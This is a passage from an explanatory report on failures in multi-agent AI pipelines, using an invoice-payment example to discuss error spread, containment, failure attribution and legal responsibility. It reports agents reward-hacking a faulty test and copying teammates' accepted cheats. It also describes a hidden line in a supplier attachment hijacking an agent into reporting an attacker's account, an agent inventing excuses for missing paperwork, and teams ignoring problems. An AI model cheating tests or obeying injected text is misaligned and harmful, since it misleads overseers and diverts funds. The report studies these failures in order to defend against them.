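Mistakes also spread through permitted channels, with no attacker involved. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rough upper bound for a chain of d agents. If each gives a wrong result with probability V, and the errors are independent, the chance that the final result is wrong is at most

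1 − (1 − V)ᵈ.

The paper defines V for agents under attack, but the arithmetic is the same for ordinary mistakes. With V = 5% and the four stages of the invoice pipeline, the bound is 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%. The real figure can be lower because a later stage may correct an earlier stage's mistake. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, model how each agent amplifies, weakens or corrects the errors it receives. Their predictions of how errors spread through the system had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results.

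Retrying a step doesn't necessarily help. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted one error at the start of calculations with three to seven steps. The average number of later steps it corrupted rose from 0.93 to 4.67 as the calculations got longer. Some of that growth is expected, since each step uses the previous step's answer. Retries repeated errors such as corrupted context because the bad data was still there. In a separate test, a model recovered from 67% of such faults when it received the correct earlier value, and from 8% when it didn't.

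Errors also become harder to notice as later stages rework them. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, changed 346 figures in a pipeline that extracts financial data, analyses it, writes a report and reviews the report. Without access to the correct figures, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the first stage's output but only 50.9% in the final report. By then, a false cost had become a growth rate and then part of a confidently worded sentence about supply chains.

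They also compared different places to check the figures, using ordinary code:

| Checks | False figures that survived |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| After the last stage | 58.4% |
| After every handover | 16.2% |

The comparison slightly disadvantages the final check, which could detect errors but not correct them. Still, the first handover check alone caught 75.4% of the false figures. This suggests comparing READ's amount for invoice 44 with the clerk's request and the purchase order before any other model uses it.

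A stage can also do harm by leaving something out. *MasDrift* (2026) uses the term "constraint loss" for a limit that is weaker or missing by the time it reaches a later agent. Suppose the clerk writes "pay only if the goods have arrived", and READ's summary omits the condition. Nothing then prompts APPROVE to check delivery. PAY's policy still limits the amount and the payee because those limits are in code, but the delivery condition was only in the clerk's message.

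Resource permissions don't stop these failures because a wrong amount below 5,000 euros requires exactly the same permission as the right one.

### Cheating that agents copy from each other

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from other agents' work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An agent could honestly fail the test, report it, or cheat by writing code to produce the expected answer, which the instructions explicitly forbade. The study covers 17 experiments and 20,111 agents.

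Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats in one experiment, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

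Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents still cheated when a teammate's cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record.

Most of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and models differ a lot. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the percentages don't measure how often this happens in a finance department.

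The reason permissions don't help is fairly clear. Every agent was supposed to read the record, write code and submit it, and cheating required nothing else. In the invoice pipeline, APPROVE might receive earlier decisions as examples, including one where another run invented an excuse for a missing purchase order and got the invoice paid. APPROVE could copy that excuse without exceeding its permissions.

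Separating the stages can still help by limiting what each model sees. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%. This is a good reason to start APPROVE on each invoice with a fresh context that leaves out old decisions. Vaid hasn't tested whether deleting rejected cheats from a shared record would stop them from spreading.

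### Cutting off a stage after an alert

If someone notices a compromise, the company can limit the damage by closing channels. *Airlock* (2026) describes a system that tracks which outputs depend on which inputs, then cuts off the affected work and lets the rest continue. In tests, after an alert, the system blocked every faulty action once the cut was complete. When a fault had spread widely, the system kept 46 percentage points more of the healthy work running than a full shutdown did.

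If the company running the invoice pipeline discovers the hidden line in supplier 9's attachment, it can use the input hashes in the audit records to find every job that read the same file. It can then hold those payments and still pay other suppliers. But the records don't help until the company discovers the line, and they don't let it recall a transfer that has already gone out.

### Which cases separation contains

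The table assumes that PAY's policy fixes the payee and that data labels survive from stage to stage.

| Case | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A hijacked READ requests a transfer | Contained | READ has no access to the bank |
| A hijacked APPROVE names a different payee | Contained | PAY can use only the account on file |
| MATCH copies confidential prices into its output | Contained | Only the released fields reach PAY |
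| READ reports a wrong amount below the limit | Partly contained | Code can compare it with the clerk's request and the purchase order, but these may be wrong too |
| A forged approval makes APPROVE suspicious | Partly contained | No improper payment goes out, but a legitimate one may wait |
| APPROVE accepts an invoice for goods that never arrived | Not contained | The transfer is within every limit |
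| The payment date depends on a competitor's price | Not contained | Each payment complies with the policy |
| APPROVE copies a bad decision from an earlier job | Not contained | Good and bad decisions need the same permission |
| An attacker controls the enforcement point | Not contained | The attacker can change or ignore the rules |

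## What step-level records settle about responsibility

Suppose version 43 of PAY's policy accidentally dropped the rule that fixes the payee. A hidden line in the attachment gets READ's model to report an attacker's account number as supplier 9's, the later stages pass it on, and PAY sends 5,000 euros to the attacker. When managers ask who was responsible, they may mean which step caused the harm, who authorised the payment, or who should answer for the loss. Step-level records can usually settle the first two questions but not the third.

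| Question | Useful records | Answer for this payment |
|---|---|---|
| Which step caused the harm? | Each stage's inputs and outputs, and the executed transfer | The false account number entered through READ's output, and PAY sent the money without comparing it with the account on file |
| Who authorised it? | Principal, invoking entity, approval, policy version, and the log of who approved that version | The clerk and APPROVE authorised a payment to supplier 9, and a manager approved the policy that let the money go elsewhere |
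| Who should answer for it? | Test results, earlier warnings, and what each person saw | Depends on contracts, law and judgement as well |

An investigator can use the hashes in the audit records to trace the steps back from PAY to READ and, if the company kept the text of the outputs, can see where the account number first appeared.

The records also separate what people authorised from what the software allowed. The clerk asked the company to pay supplier 9, and nobody asked it to pay the attacker. The transfer went through because version 43 permitted it, so the approval of version 43 is an important part of the investigation.

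Supplier 9 still hasn't received its money. Whether the company has to pay again may depend on its contract with the supplier and on the law, especially if the attacker got in through the supplier's mailbox. If an outside firm built the pipeline, that firm's contract may limit what the company can recover from it.

Somebody also has to judge what each person could have known and prevented. The developer dropped the payee rule, but may have asked for a review that never took place. The manager approved version 43, but may have seen only a list of added rules, which would not have shown that the payee rule was gone. The clerk could have stopped the payment only if the screen showed the account number. Records can establish many of these facts, but not how careful a reasonable manager would have been. Shah and Kathrotia also separate finding the cause of a technical failure from allocating legal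 or organisational responsibility.

### Finding the step from ordinary logs

Without records that link each stage's inputs to its outputs, an investigator has to infer the cause of a failure from a log of messages and tool calls. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well language models can do this. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems.

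They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. If τ is the original run and τ′ is the run with the mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to match, the mistake is decisive when

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion, so even the reference labels involve some judgement.

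The best of the first methods had GPT-4o read the log one step at a time and stop at the first mistake it identified. It found the right step in 14.2% of cases on average, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. Naming the responsible agent was easier, and a model that read the whole log at once did so correctly in 53.5% of cases, compared with about 21% for guessing.

Later methods do much better. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, describe a system that works roughly as follows:

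1. It links each step to the later steps that used its results or instructions.
2. It marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements.
3. It traces where each suspected error came from and what it affected.
4. A model compares the suspects, asking whether a correct alternative was possible at that point and would have changed the outcome.

In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the count given at step 19 was wrong. DeFA identified step 16 as the source of the error, as the experts had. Over the whole Who&When benchmark, it found the right step in 52.7% of runs and the right agent in 72.3%. These are among the best results so far, but they may not be the highest, since other methods from the same month, such as *BLADE* (2026), also report scores on the benchmark.

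Newer models alone don't explain the improvement. When Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models directly in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, the models found the right step in only 3% to 22% of cases, depending on the model and the part of the benchmark. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step 28% of the time when it read the whole log, and 46% when their system first selected the related steps and organised them. In both cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had the correct answer to the original task.

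Failures are harder to attribute in longer logs. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a score of 55.2% on the part of Who&When with about 9 steps per run, but 29.3% on the part with about 52. The source of the errors may also matter. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a system on labelled failures to rank steps by their wording. It did very well on errors researchers had planted but much worse on natural failures.

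| Source | Failed runs | Average length | Right step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When, 184 runs | 22 steps | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When, 184 runs | 22 steps | 46.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, 184 runs | 22 steps | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA, 1,140 runs | 156 steps | 23.6% |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 6,257 runs with planted errors | 6 records | 90.9% |
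| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant, 218 natural failures | 27 steps | 27.1% |

The 14.2% figure is an average that gives the two parts of Who&When equal weight. Counting every run equally would raise it to about 16%, which barely changes the comparison with DeFA. The two results for RecordRoute are harder to compare because the runs with planted errors were also much shorter, so there were fewer steps to choose from.

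Shah and Kathrotia identified the responsible step in 98.3% of faulty runs using full records. Those faults were planted too, so the figure for natural failures could be much lower. The records should still help, because they contain the links between steps that DeFA has to infer. A good test would be to collect such records for natural failures and measure how much DeFA improves with them.

Ordinary logs may be more useful for finding patterns than for judging a single case. On the longer Who&When runs, all three of the first methods agreed with the experts on which agent caused the most failures. A company could use such a method to decide which stage to repair first, but an accuracy of 52.7% is far too low to justify blaming someone for the payment on invoice 44.

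### What the decisive step leaves out

In the example, either correcting READ's output or checking the payee in PAY would have saved the money. The benchmark's rule selects READ because it came earlier. That convention is reasonable for scoring a test but poor for assigning blame, because the company expected READ to be vulnerable to hidden text and relied on PAY's policy to limit the damage.

The rule was also missing before the run started, so a method that selects from the logged steps can identify PAY but not the meeting where a manager approved version 43.

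Sometimes no stage before PAY has made a mistake. If an intruder in supplier 9's mailbox had changed the visible account number on the invoice, READ would have worked correctly by copying it accurately. The investigation would then have to cover the mailbox, which belongs to another company and has its own logs.

### An impossibility result

Even complete records might not allow a fair division of responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove that in some groups of people and AI agents, no division meets four requirements at once:

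- **Attributability:** only a party that affected the outcome can bear responsibility for it.
- **Foreseeability:** a party's share can't exceed the probability with which it could have predicted the outcome when it acted.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one party bears more than a negligible share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 100%.

The result applies to groups with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. Each AI agent has two relevant scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and epistemic autonomy is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Multiplying the two gives its combined autonomy. Let Λ be the lowest combined autonomy of any AI agent in such a loop, and n the number of parties in the smallest loop. The argument then runs:

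1. Nobody in the loop can predict its outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ.
2. By the foreseeability requirement, nobody's share can exceed 1 − Λ, so all the shares together come to at most n(1 − Λ).
3. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if Λ > 1 − 1/n.

With three parties, the threshold is about 0.667. If Λ is 0.7, each party can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, so at least 10% is left unassigned. Attributability, foreseeability and completeness are enough to produce this contradiction. Non-vacuity can add a stricter limit, depending on how large a share counts as more than negligible.

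The invoice pipeline has no such loop if data moves only from READ to PAY. Tibebu and Shemtaga exempt one-way systems, however autonomous their agents are. A loop could appear if APPROVE sends a doubtful invoice to the budget holder, reads the reply and revises its decision. That loop has two parties, so the threshold is 0.5. If APPROVE acted outside what the budget holder would approve 30% of the time and had an epistemic autonomy of 0.8, its combined autonomy would be 0.24, below the threshold. The company could remove the loop by making the budget holder's answer final.

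There is good reason not to rely too heavily on either the impossibility or the exemption, because the foreseeability requirement is much stricter than ordinary ideas of negligence. If a developer leaves out a payee check and expects fraud on one invoice in a thousand, the developer can bear at most 0.1% of the responsibility under this requirement when fraud happens. A court would more likely ask whether this kind of harm was foreseeable and whether the developer took reasonable care.

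The same requirement causes problems even without a loop. If four people each saw a 0.1% chance of fraud, their shares could total at most 0.4%. The proof that one-way systems are exempt excludes such cases by assuming that the contributors' chances of predicting the outcome add up to at least 100%, which can easily be false for a rare accident. The absence of a loop is therefore not enough to exempt the invoice pipeline.

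The impossibility proof also assumes that nobody outside the loop affects the outcome. The person who wrote PAY's policy is outside any loop between APPROVE and the budget holder, but clearly affects where the money can go. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked their result on 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real organisations.

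The result is most useful as a warning about dividing blame among individuals when people and highly autonomous agents keep adjusting to each other. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention collective responsibility as an alternative, and courts can already hold each of several defendants liable for all of an indivisible harm.

Better records of a payment don't change what anyone could have predicted before it was made. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits can't remove the impossibility while autonomy stays the same. But audit records can help indirectly. If the budget holder uses them to study APPROVE's past decisions and learns to predict it better, APPROVE's epistemic autonomy falls.

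### Naming an owner for each stage

Responsibility also affects how carefully a group works before anything goes wrong. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming a safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help.

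Naming a human owner for each stage might help in a similar way. If PAY has an owner, that person knows they are responsible for checking changes to its policy. The audit system can also send them the stage's blocked requests, which might otherwise go unread because everyone assumes somebody else is checking the log.

However, a safety lead for a whole team has a different job from the owner of one stage. The owner of READ might assume that PAY verifies the account number, while the owner of PAY assumes that MATCH has done so. Each could run their own stage properly and still leave the number unchecked. The company therefore also needs one person responsible for the whole job, including the handovers. That person could publish a short list of which stage performs each check, much like the coordinator's safety specification. If PAY is listed as verifying the account number, a test with a false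 one would show whether it does.

An owner also needs the authority to change the stage's policy and stop the stage, and enough time to review it. Otherwise, naming an owner is only a way of deciding in advance whom to blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga make the related point that if a human overseer takes a share of the responsibility without having affected the outcome, the shares can add up to 100%, but both attributability and foreseeability are lost.

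Srinivasan and colleagues' finding concerns roles within teams of AI agents, so it is only indirect evidence about human owners. A company could test the idea by sending known bad invoices through its pipeline, with and without named owners, and counting how many get stopped.

### What the EU AI Act and NIST require

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires both providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep records. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system.

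| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, in enough detail to trace how it works, identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 19 | The provider must keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period, normally at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer must do the same for the logs under its control, and must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |

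The EU AI Act's rules for most high-risk uses were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and its rules for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A company should check whether the postponement has taken effect to know which dates apply.

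Paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties probably don't apply to the invoice pipeline. They would apply to many systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Even for those systems, Article 12 refers to events, not to steps or stages. It lists the fields a log must contain only for remote biometric identification. A regulator might decide that a complicated recruitment pipeline needs stage-level records to be traceable, but the Act doesn't explicitly require a separate identity, purpose or record for each step.

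In the United States, the NIST concept paper by Booth and colleagues creates no duties. It is a draft from February 2026, and the comment period closed on 2 April. Booth and colleagues ask how to tie an agent's actions to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny them. They also propose linking users to the agents that act for them, and recording actions under the agent's own identity. These ideas would help establish who authorised a payment, but the paper doesn't specify a record for each step.

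NIST said it might follow the comments with a project description and a call for collaborators. The aim is a practice guide based on an example system that NIST would build with commercial products. The first version would focus on agents inside organisations and exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, so it might cover the invoice pipeline but not an agent that supplier 9 uses to send its invoices.

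Neither the Act nor the concept paper would require the firm that built the invoice pipeline to provide a record for each step. If the company wants those records, it should require them in the contract and specify who keeps them and who may see them after a disputed payment.
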